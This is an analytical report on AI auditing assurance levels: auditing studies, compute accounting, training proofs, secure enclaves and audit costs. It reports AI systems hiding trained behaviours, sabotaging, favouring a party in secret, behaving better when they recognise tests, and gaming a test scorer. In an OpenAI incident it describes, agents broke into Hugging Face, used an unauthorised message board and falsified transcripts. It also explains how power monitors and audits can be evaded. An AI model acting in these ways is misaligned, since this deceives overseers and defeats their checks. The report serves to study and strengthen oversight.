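Human auditors are expensive and cannot audit the same model blind twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

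With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. It did best with three black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for it, at 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%. White-box tools did worse than these three. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with the most thorough training against confessing. One white-box tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

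Looking inside the model clearly helped in some cases. With chat alone, only 1 of 16 audits found one model's bias against AI regulation. A tool that sorts activations into recognisable topics raised this to 8, and one that describes them in plain language raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools with varied prompts reached 15.

How Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools it used. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded on average in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a real model does not know which group that model resembles.

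A stronger agent might make better use of white-box tools. Haiku 4.5 often ignored its tools, and it never used one of the simpler ones in two thirds of the audits that offered it. So the study is better evidence of how auditors use access than of what that access could reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for instance, a model refused to admit that it knew a user's gender, although its activations carried a strong signal of the answer. The auditors had been told in advance what kind of secret to look for.

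Such prior knowledge can matter more than the number of queries. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models that secretly favoured a particular party. Detection was 0% when auditors did not know which party the model favoured, even if they knew the circumstances in which it would act. It rose modestly once they knew the party. Auditors are more likely to learn who the party is from training data or staff than from the model, which is an argument for outside-the-box access.

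In an experiment at Anthropic, detecting saboteurs depended on human judgement. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly and gave each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% of being a saboteur.

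The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts for the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others when it wrote its summary. The researcher, who had no deeper access than the software, found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The task was also easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit and the researcher was a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

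The most favourable result for black-box auditing comes from medicine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and added eight clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Access to the weights added almost nothing in the two models where Liu and Yang supplied them. Astra's description of the model scored 0.951 out of 1 for matching its behaviour with the weights, and 0.947 from queries alone.

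These models take 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and cannot recognise or resist an audit. Liu and Yang wrote a script for the purpose, and it found all 24 flaws. The result suggests that a competent auditor can audit simple, passive systems without access to the weights. It is weak evidence about a frontier model, because nobody can survey all the inputs such a model could receive.

### How often auditors accused the innocent

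A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because an auditor who reports every model as faulty will catch every faulty one. Several of these studies could not measure the false positive rate.

| Study | Access or method | Faults found | Innocent models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, March 2025 | Differed between teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | No decoys built to mislead |
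| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | Transcripts and prompts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Weights, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Weights, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated auditor and a human | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat alone; best black-box tool | 35.5%; 58.0% of audits | None included |
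| *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* | Five black-box techniques, beneficiary unknown | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Liu and Yang | Queries only | 69 of 72 audits | Not counted by model (see below) |

The scoring in *AuditBench* hides false accusations, because an agent that makes nine of them and one true accusation gets full marks. Liu and Yang did check for false accusations. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could test, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the testable reports described something that was not in the model. A company that received such a list would have to sort the true findings from the rest, and could use the errors to discredit the auditor.

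False accusations would matter more outside the laboratory, where faulty models are presumably rarer. In the games, between two fifths and all of the models had a planted fault, and the auditors expected to find some. Suppose that one model in 100 is sandbagging, and that an auditor catches 90% of sandbaggers but wrongly accuses 10% of the rest. The auditor would accuse about 11 of every 100 models, and on average only one accusation in 12 would be right.

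Longer audits raise the risk of false alarms unless the auditor corrects for the number of checks. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated an honest company whose reported figures varied only by chance. A single check wrongly flagged it about 5% of the time, as designed. Over four checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rose to between 16.5% and 19.5%, close to the 18.5% expected from 1 − 0.95⁴. With a stricter threshold for each check, that chance stayed at or below 6.5%. Over 100 uncorrected checks, a false alarm would be almost certain. But a stricter threshold makes each check miss more real violations, and continuous monitoring at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would involve many checks.

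### Models that recognise a test

All these methods rely on a model behaving roughly the same under test as it does elsewhere. But frontier models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave better when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less.

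Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. One group found that the model Kimi K2.5 refused more harmful requests because it recognised the test. Another group, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found at most small effects on the answers of several openly available models.

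A large effect would weaken an audit in the same way as the subtle errors in the earlier calculation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it treats as real, but detects four in five tests and behaves well in those. The auditor would need 299 tests instead of 59 for a 95% chance of catching it, and no number of tests would be enough if the model detected all of them.

Reading the chain of thought reveals that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes this down. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements in which internal signs that a model recognized a test were considerably more common than statements that it did. Training on documents that describe how tests work can also make a model score as safer without mentioning a test in its reasoning. An auditor who finds no such mention has therefore not shown that the test was fair.

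The best reason to want white-box access despite the *AuditBench* results is that it could help show whether a model can tell tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that once models can recognise tests, an absence of failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposes that auditors train probes to check whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use. If they do, good behaviour in tests may not carry over. But a model can recognise a test and behave no differently, so this result lowers confidence in a favourable conclusion without proving misconduct. Records of what the model did in real use avoid this problem, if the auditor can get them.

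### Six days at OpenAI

The August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows what such records can add. OpenAI's agents broke in while taking a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three investigators received and how far they trusted it.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with their full chains of thought. The investigators spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but could not search the company's systems themselves.

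From this they established that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An outsider with API access could hardly have discovered any of this, because the events took place inside the company and mostly involved a model that outsiders could not use.

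More time and more records improved the findings. The investigators had planned to spend two days on the premises and at first saw about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. They revised the report substantially both times. For example, until the third visit they had thought that a recurring label in the messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

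They also tested how complete the broader set was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

The investigators could not query the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and said it had also closed to its own researchers. The agreed scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, earlier incidents, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's safeguards. The Decoder reported that METR accepts that a full investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

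The records were not fully reliable. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise but could not confirm it. The agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were all minor and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who takes logs as direct evidence therefore has to ask whether the AI system under audit could have written to them.

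The three investigators also could not read all the material they had received, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. One of the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, but they could not have finished the work in the time available without it. With deeper access, the investigation was limited mainly by what the investigators could check, rather than by what the company would share.

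### What would settle the matter

None of this evidence concerns a company that deceives its auditor. Taylor and colleagues compare their red team to a malicious developer because it trained models to fool evaluators. But the game's rules guaranteed the blue team the real weights and genuine transcripts, and a malicious developer would not guarantee either. OpenAI invited the investigators in and answered their questions. The experiments bear on whether auditors can catch a deceptive model with the company's help, so they don't show that AAL-3 catches a deceptive company.

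The Institute's games were also small, with ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from them. *AuditBench* is much larger, but it tests one modest agent on behaviours that researchers added to a finished model. Those behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually during training.

A direct test would be a blind audit of planted faults at each level. The organisers would prepare a mock developer with models, test logs, computing records and staff to interview. Some versions would be clean. Others would contain an honest error, a subtle one, or something the staff had been told to hide, such as an unreported training run. The organisers would randomly assign teams of similar skill to the levels, without telling them how many faults there were, if any. They would set the judging rules beforehand, as Liu and Yang did, and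 count false accusations as well as faults found.

Access and time increase together across the four levels, so a better result at a higher level could be due to the extra time rather than the deeper access. To separate the two, the test would also need groups that combine one level's access with another's time, such as AAL-1 access for three months and AAL-2 access for three weeks.

The comparison would need many audits, but not an unrealistic number. Distinguishing a 50% detection rate from an 80% rate with reasonable reliability takes about 40 audits in each group. If each audit took 160 person-hours, as the Institute's first phase did, each group would need 6,400 person-hours, or between three and four years of one person's work. Three-month audits by a full team would take far more hours, so the organisers would probably have to use automated auditors for most of the audits and human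 teams for a sample.

Brundage and colleagues in effect predict that AAL-2 teams should find many more careless errors than AAL-1 teams but hardly any more hidden training runs, and that AAL-3 teams should find most of the hidden runs too. If AAL-2 teams did no better than AAL-1 teams when both had the same amount of time, companies could offer longer audits instead of deeper access. If AAL-3 teams missed the hidden runs as often as the other teams, a relying party would have little reason to pay for AAL-3 as protection against fraud.

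## Whether an auditor can show that nothing was left out

AAL-3 auditors can find a hidden training run only if they can tell when the evidence is incomplete. This is hardest with small acts, such as switching off one safeguard for an afternoon or copying a model's weights to a drive. Either could do serious harm, but neither uses much computing power or requires anyone to write a document.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine technical tools, which limit how much a company could have hidden, with older methods such as paying whistleblowers. Auditors need both because different omissions leave different traces. A large secret training run occupies thousands of chips and uses a lot of electricity, but if someone copies a drive, that person's memory may be the only evidence.

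### Accounting for computing power

Compute accounting lets an auditor look for a training run that nobody recorded. The auditor lists the company's chips and works out how much computing they could have done in a given period. The company declares which jobs the chips ran, and the auditor checks those jobs, for example by re-running parts of them. The computing capacity left over after subtracting the verified jobs is the most that a hidden job could have used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove a negative, since the company had no capacity left for a forbidden run if the verified jobs used all of its data centres' capacity and none of them belonged to such a run.

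A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much depends on the size of the run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the auditor cannot account for 2% of this work, the company could have hidden a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. To rule out smaller runs, the auditor has to account for more of the work.

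| Size of hidden run (operations) | Unexplained share must be below | Chips needed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 2% | About 2,000 for 90 days |
| 10²⁴ | 0.3% | About 320 for 90 days |
| 10²¹ | 0.0003% | One for 29 days |

The last row is about the size of a fine-tuning run. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10²¹ operations would train a model with 100 billion parameters on more than a billion tokens. Auditors will therefore be able to put limits on large hidden runs long before they can do so for small ones.

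The 40% figure also has to be accurate. If the chips were running at 41% of capacity, they would have performed an extra 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the 2% gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another source of uncertainty. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A company could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use those operations for something else. In mid-2025, the same report rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and put the time needed at less than a year. Later measurements suggest that this was optimistic.

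Some of those measurements come from electricity meters, which an auditor can read without trusting the company's software. But the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules on Nvidia's A100 chip. A company could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saved for hidden work, and the total would still be plausible for the declared work alone.

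Even an auditor who knows the format of the declared work cannot use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in that format. (The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format.) This is a cautious upper limit, and in a real test the researchers hid 0.41 on the same measure. The limit falls to 0.059 if the auditor can re-run the declared work on similar chips, knows how fast the company's chips ran, and can assume that the hidden work resembles two particular AI workloads on a chip that is already warm. Nobody yet has a practical way to observe the chips' speed from outside. Kimpson and colleagues tested only one type of chip and do not claim that their limits apply to a whole data centre. If the 0.059 limit did apply to the hypothetical company above, the company could still hide a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

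Power meters are better at recognising training than at measuring how much computing took place. Large training runs repeat the same cycle of work, which produces a regular pattern in power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports simulations in which at least 96% of undisguised training runs were detected, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked: drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

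In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that real chips drew during permitted work and trained a monitor to flag anything different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which he interleaved hidden training with ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. With a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips, that rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would need a way to combine the signals. The monitor can also miss training without any sign of failure if the company runs training while the auditor records what is supposed to be permitted work, because the monitor then learns to treat training as normal.

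All these methods require the auditor to know where the chips are. To find undeclared ones, Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of firms that supply data centres, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could use satellite images, including infrared ones, to find suspicious sites to visit, and could check known sites for hidden rooms. If a company spreads its training over many small sites, inspectors will have more trouble finding them. Whistleblowers could still report them, and auditors who track chips from the factory onwards might notice that some are missing.

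### Proving how a model was trained

To account for a large training run, the auditor has to know that the company carried it out as declared. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Shavit had already called the obvious procedure, repeating the run, unworkable, partly because developers would not hand over their data, weights and settings.

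In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a method that requires fewer resources. A training run is a series of updates that each adjust the weights in response to a batch of data. At every update, a program on the developer's machines takes short fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after, and the other values that the next update depends on. It signs these as one record and links it to the previous one. The fingerprint of the weights at the end of one update must match the fingerprint at the start of the next. The program also replays randomly chosen updates to check that they give the recorded results. A verifier can later compare the chain of records with the finished model to check whether the developer trained it on a particular piece of data.

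Training a model with 2 billion parameters took up to 1.19 times as long with the method and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is acceptable, but frontier models are much larger. The method also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make this difficult. An auditor who expects a company to spend heavily on cheating would want stronger protection.

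Random replay is much better at catching large frauds than small ones. If the program replays 1% of updates, the replays alone would have about a 95% chance of exposing a developer who falsified 300 updates, but only a 1% chance of exposing one who falsified a single update.

A proof of training covers one model and cannot show that the company trained no others. It still helps an auditor check for omissions, because each verified run accounts for some of the computing power, which the auditor can subtract from the total.

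### Checking that customers get the audited model

A company could keep perfect records of one model and give its customers another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical check for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the public service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's open Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some of the changes may have been harmless, such as compressing the model to save money.

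*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, and one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers detectably different from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because it covers only the prompts sampled. A company might also recognise the auditor's account and send that account's queries to the audited model. Auditors can make this harder by testing through ordinary customer accounts.

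*From Models to Services* (2026) points out that someone without a trusted copy of the model can only compare a service with its own past answers. An auditor with access to the audited model can compare the service with that model instead. But Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether testers could reliably detect changes to the software around a model, such as its filters. So even if the service runs the right weights, the test might not detect that an employee has switched off a safeguard.

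Replaying real traffic would be a stricter check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that intercepts every network connection into or out of a data centre and keeps a tamper-evident record of the traffic. An auditor could later re-run some of the recorded inputs on separate machines and check whether the outputs match the record exactly. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), re-running a random sample of 50 batches a day would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used by a service the size of OpenRouter, which passes queries to many companies' models. Three server processors could handle this work, or about 275 on pessimistic assumptions.

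The network device is meant to make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building. It does not directly prevent the work, and it would not detect a drive carried out in somebody's pocket. Its designers leave the search for secret transmitters to others.

### Machines that report on themselves

Hardware attestation gives an auditor evidence about a machine's software that does not depend on the company's word. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise that chip's signature. When the machine starts, it calculates a hash for each layer of software, a short code that changes if any part of that layer changes. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number from the auditor, so the company cannot reuse an old report. The auditor,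 or someone the auditor trusts, then builds the expected software from its public source code and checks that its hashes match the signed ones.

The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the software are secret and the manufacturer vouches for the signatures. The auditor must also assume that the manufacturer does not collude with whoever runs the machine. Researchers have found flaws in earlier secure chips, so a valid signature is not conclusive.

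If the expected software includes the safety filters, attestation can reveal that one is missing, which the statistical tests may not. Auditors cannot yet use attestation to measure how much work a chip has done. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this would need trustworthy monitoring firmware that did not yet exist. Attestation also cannot detect a machine that sends no reports, so the auditor needs a complete list of machines.

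Tamper-evident logs protect records after someone has made them. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who edits an old entry changes every later hash. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest hash will notice the change. But the log cannot reveal an event that nobody entered, or show that an entry was true when written.

### Evidence that the company has to protect

Like arms inspectors, AI companies face a trade-off between transparency and security. To verify a training run, auditors need details of the data and methods that competitors would like to copy. If auditors hold a copy of the model's weights, thieves have a second place to steal them from.

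Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting auditors thoroughly and dividing the most sensitive material among them. This limits the damage that one careless or corrupt auditor can do, but if nobody sees all the evidence, contradictions between its parts may go unnoticed. They also suggest using AI to summarise documents without the sensitive details. The auditor would still have to make sure that the summary left out nothing important.

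Secure enclaves offer a technical way around the conflict. An enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer, and the chip encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Two parties can use attestation to check which software is inside. They can then send in their secrets and receive only the results they agreed on.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small test. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing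 on what to run. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a company would want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot protected no real secrets.

After AVERI's August 2026 pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own secret questions. Trask and colleagues describe a design for such tests in which each side can also hide parts of its code from the other. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

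In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Enclaves normally protect users against a cloud provider acting alone, so the evaluators did not have to trust Google to behave well. But they did have to trust that Google could not break the hardware's protections and that the chip makers would not help it do so.

Isaac, Messing and Lum explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that the pilot was designed to stop test questions from leaking. It did not establish whether Google's customers get the model that was tested or what other models Google has. An auditor could check the model's identity if the servers that customers use also attested to the weights they run. The technology for this is partly in place. Anthropic has described tools for decrypting data only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, although the tools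 are meant to protect weights and users' data. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let an auditor rely on mathematics rather than on a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the company to one version of the model. It then runs a calculation on the model and produces a proof that the result is correct. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

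These proofs are still too slow for most uses. *From Models to Services* cites a method that takes up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, to show which data and updates the developer used. For full training, Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day per update, and a training run has many thousands of updates. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation, so a company might be able to prove that it ran a declared job without using the computing power it claimed.

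An auditor who uses an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof gets answers to questions that the two sides agreed on in advance. This works for a known test, but auditors often discover omissions by accident. If the three investigators at OpenAI had received only answers to questions they had set beforehand, they might not have known that transcripts were missing.

### Inspections, interviews and rewards

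Auditors can also use methods that require no new technology. At AAL-4, inspectors would visit data centres without warning and interview staff at short notice, which would give the company less time to turn a filter back on or rehearse its answers. Surprise visits work best against lasting violations. If a company switches off a safeguard for one day in 90, inspectors who visit on 12 random days have only a 13% chance of being there that day. Embedded evaluators would have a better chance, since they work in the company every day with at least an ordinary employee's access. Brundage and colleagues point out that American regulators already use this approach at nuclear power plants and the most important financial institutions.

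Employees may know about things that no instrument recorded. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties for anyone who reports stolen weights or undeclared computing power. In the ACFE's data, tips expose more workplace frauds than any other method, and a reward gives employees a reason to come forward despite the risk to their careers. Staff at an AI company may also own valuable shares that would fall in price if they reported a scandal, so a small bounty might not persuade them.

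Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a secret that many people know. Suppose each of them has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one will report it is 92%, but if three people know, it is only 14%. A large secret training run probably needs dozens of engineers, while one person can copy a drive. Like compute accounting, whistleblowing is therefore weak against small violations, and an auditor who combines the two will still be poorly protected against them.

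Brundage and colleagues, like Baker and colleagues, want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. This rule doesn't affect a company that appears to cooperate fully and never mentions the item it left out.

### Whether better tools will close the gap

Brundage and colleagues mostly treat completeness as an engineering problem that funding and pilot projects could solve, possibly by 2027. Progress with enclaves supports this view. In two years, enclave tests went from a public model and five rows of data to a commercial model and genuinely secret questions. Keeping Liu and Sharma's records adds less than a fifth to training time, and disguising a training run from a power meter appears to be expensive. But these results come from small models, simulated data centres and a few chips. Researchers still have to make the tools work together in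 a large data centre whose owner is trying to defeat them.

For the largest training runs, the tools may not need to be very precise. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use about a third of the hypothetical company's computation over 90 days. An auditor who had verified 70% of that computation could rule out a hidden run of that size, provided that the list of chips was complete and the figure for their use was right.

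The sceptical view that some deception will always escape detection is more convincing for small acts. To rule out a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ operations, the auditor would have to know about every chip, including rented ones, that the company's staff could use for a month. Better compute accounting would not reveal that someone had copied a drive. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at AAL-4 could detect "even relatively small hidden training runs", but they do not say how small, so a government cannot tell whether that includes a fine-tuning run that removes a model's safeguards.

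When an act leaves almost no trace, an auditor can more realistically examine how difficult the company has made it than whether it happened. The auditor can check whether the machines that hold the weights accept external drives, whether anyone can reach them alone, and whether one employee can switch off a filter without a colleague's approval. If the controls are strong, the auditor can conclude that a secret copy of the weights is unlikely, but can't rule one out.

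## What each level costs, and when the next one is worth paying for

An auditor can usually reduce the remaining doubt about a secret copy or a hidden training run by doing more work, but this makes the audit more expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost around $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to these figures. AVERI's pilot with Google in August 2026 does not narrow them, because AVERI took no payment for it.

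Staff costs offer a rough check on these estimates. AVERI's target of $13 million would pay for 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, including all its other spending. At that rate, the AAL-1 estimate would pay for a team of four for two to four months, and $1 million would pay for a team of eight for about three months. Both fit the durations Brundage and colleagues give for those levels.

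The estimate for AAL-3 looks low. At the same rate, $5 million a year would pay for 11 people, a small team to follow everything a frontier developer does. AAL-4 is even harder to fit into the same range because it needs several teams that share no dependencies. Three teams at $5 million each would cost $15 million a year, not including the cost of chips destroyed to look for tampering.

### Where the money goes

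Higher levels cost more mainly because they take longer. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks or months, while an AAL-3 audit takes years. The developer's staff also have to find documents, set up access and answer questions, and the auditor's fee does not cover their time. Even the six-day investigation at OpenAI took up the time of nine researchers. An AAL-3 auditor can interview everyone relevant throughout the engagement.

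Deeper access also costs more to protect. The company may have to give auditors monitored computers, set aside rooms on its premises or build a sealed environment for their tests. Auditors need computing power to repeat the company's tests and to run AI systems that read logs. AAL-2 requires some continuous monitoring, and AAL-3 and above require much more. The monitoring systems probably cost more to build than to run. Brundage and colleagues say that automation, and spreading the initial investment over several years, could reduce costs over time.

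Automation should reduce the cost of repetitive work, such as running tests, comparing model versions and searching transcripts. People would still have to check the results, as the researcher did in Anthropic's experiment when the software's report missed two of the three saboteurs. Automation will probably save less on unannounced inspections, or on interviews where an auditor has to judge whether someone is withholding information.

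Total spending may not fall even if each check becomes cheaper. Brundage and colleagues point out that as the consequences of missing a problem grow, it may be right to spend more on computing power for audits, which could cancel the saving. For example, if the price of a test halves, an auditor may sensibly run it twice as often on a more dangerous model.

### The record of the Common Criteria

Computer security has had a graded scale for much longer. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software, developed by six countries including the United States and Germany. Mead (2006), in *The Common Criteria*, lists the standard's seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). The vendor writes a security target stating what the product is supposed to do, and a laboratory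 checks the product against it. As with an AI audit, a high level indicates confidence in the vendor's claims, which may be modest.

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), founded in 1997 by two US government agencies, ran the American scheme. From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in *Information Assurance* (2006).

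GAO collected costs and durations for EAL2 to EAL4 from the laboratories, and its charts run up to $350,000 and 25 months. Some of the other published figures are higher. Shostack's *Common Criteria* quotes a 2004 article that gives separate ranges for EAL2 and EAL4, based on laboratory feedback. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) refers to studies of a typical evaluation. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the GAO review, a Cisco manager says how long the process commonly took. Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* cites an industry group's 2004 estimate.

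| Source of the figures | Level | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, quoted by Shostack | EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months |
| Laboratories, quoted by Shostack | EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years |
| Laboratories, charted by GAO | EAL2 to EAL4 | Up to $350,000 | Up to 25 months |
| Studies cited by Jackson | Typical evaluation | $250,000 | 2 years |
| Cisco manager, in Nextgov | Not stated | Not stated | 10–18 months |
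| Industry group, cited by Federal News Network | Not stated | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars | Not stated |

These figures differ partly because people measured different things. GAO found that laboratories timed an evaluation from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, while vendors timed it from their decision to seek a certificate until they received it. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. A laboratory's price would likewise leave out the vendor's own labour, and anyone who budgets for an AI audit from the auditor's quotation alone could overlook the same cost.

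#### What the extra effort bought

The evaluations did improve products. NIAP officials told GAO that laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. At Jackson's typical price of $250,000, that is roughly $100,000 per fix. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited also said that evaluations had improved how they developed products. According to the article that Shostack quotes, evaluators had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products, and vendors had added or extended security features in about 40%.

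The same article reports that every product evaluated until then had passed. GAO noted that a vendor could pass by removing a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The certificate would be accurate but would cover less of the product. An AI developer could similarly narrow its claim after the auditor found a problem, so a relying party should ask how the claim changed during the audit.

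These figures don't show what a higher level added. The lowest price roughly tripled between EAL2 and EAL4, but NIAP had not collected the data to tell whether evaluators found more flaws at EAL4. Its officials said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories made this data difficult to collect. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures. AI auditors could report from the start how many material problems they found at each assurance level, without naming the companies.

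#### Whether evaluators were testing the paperwork

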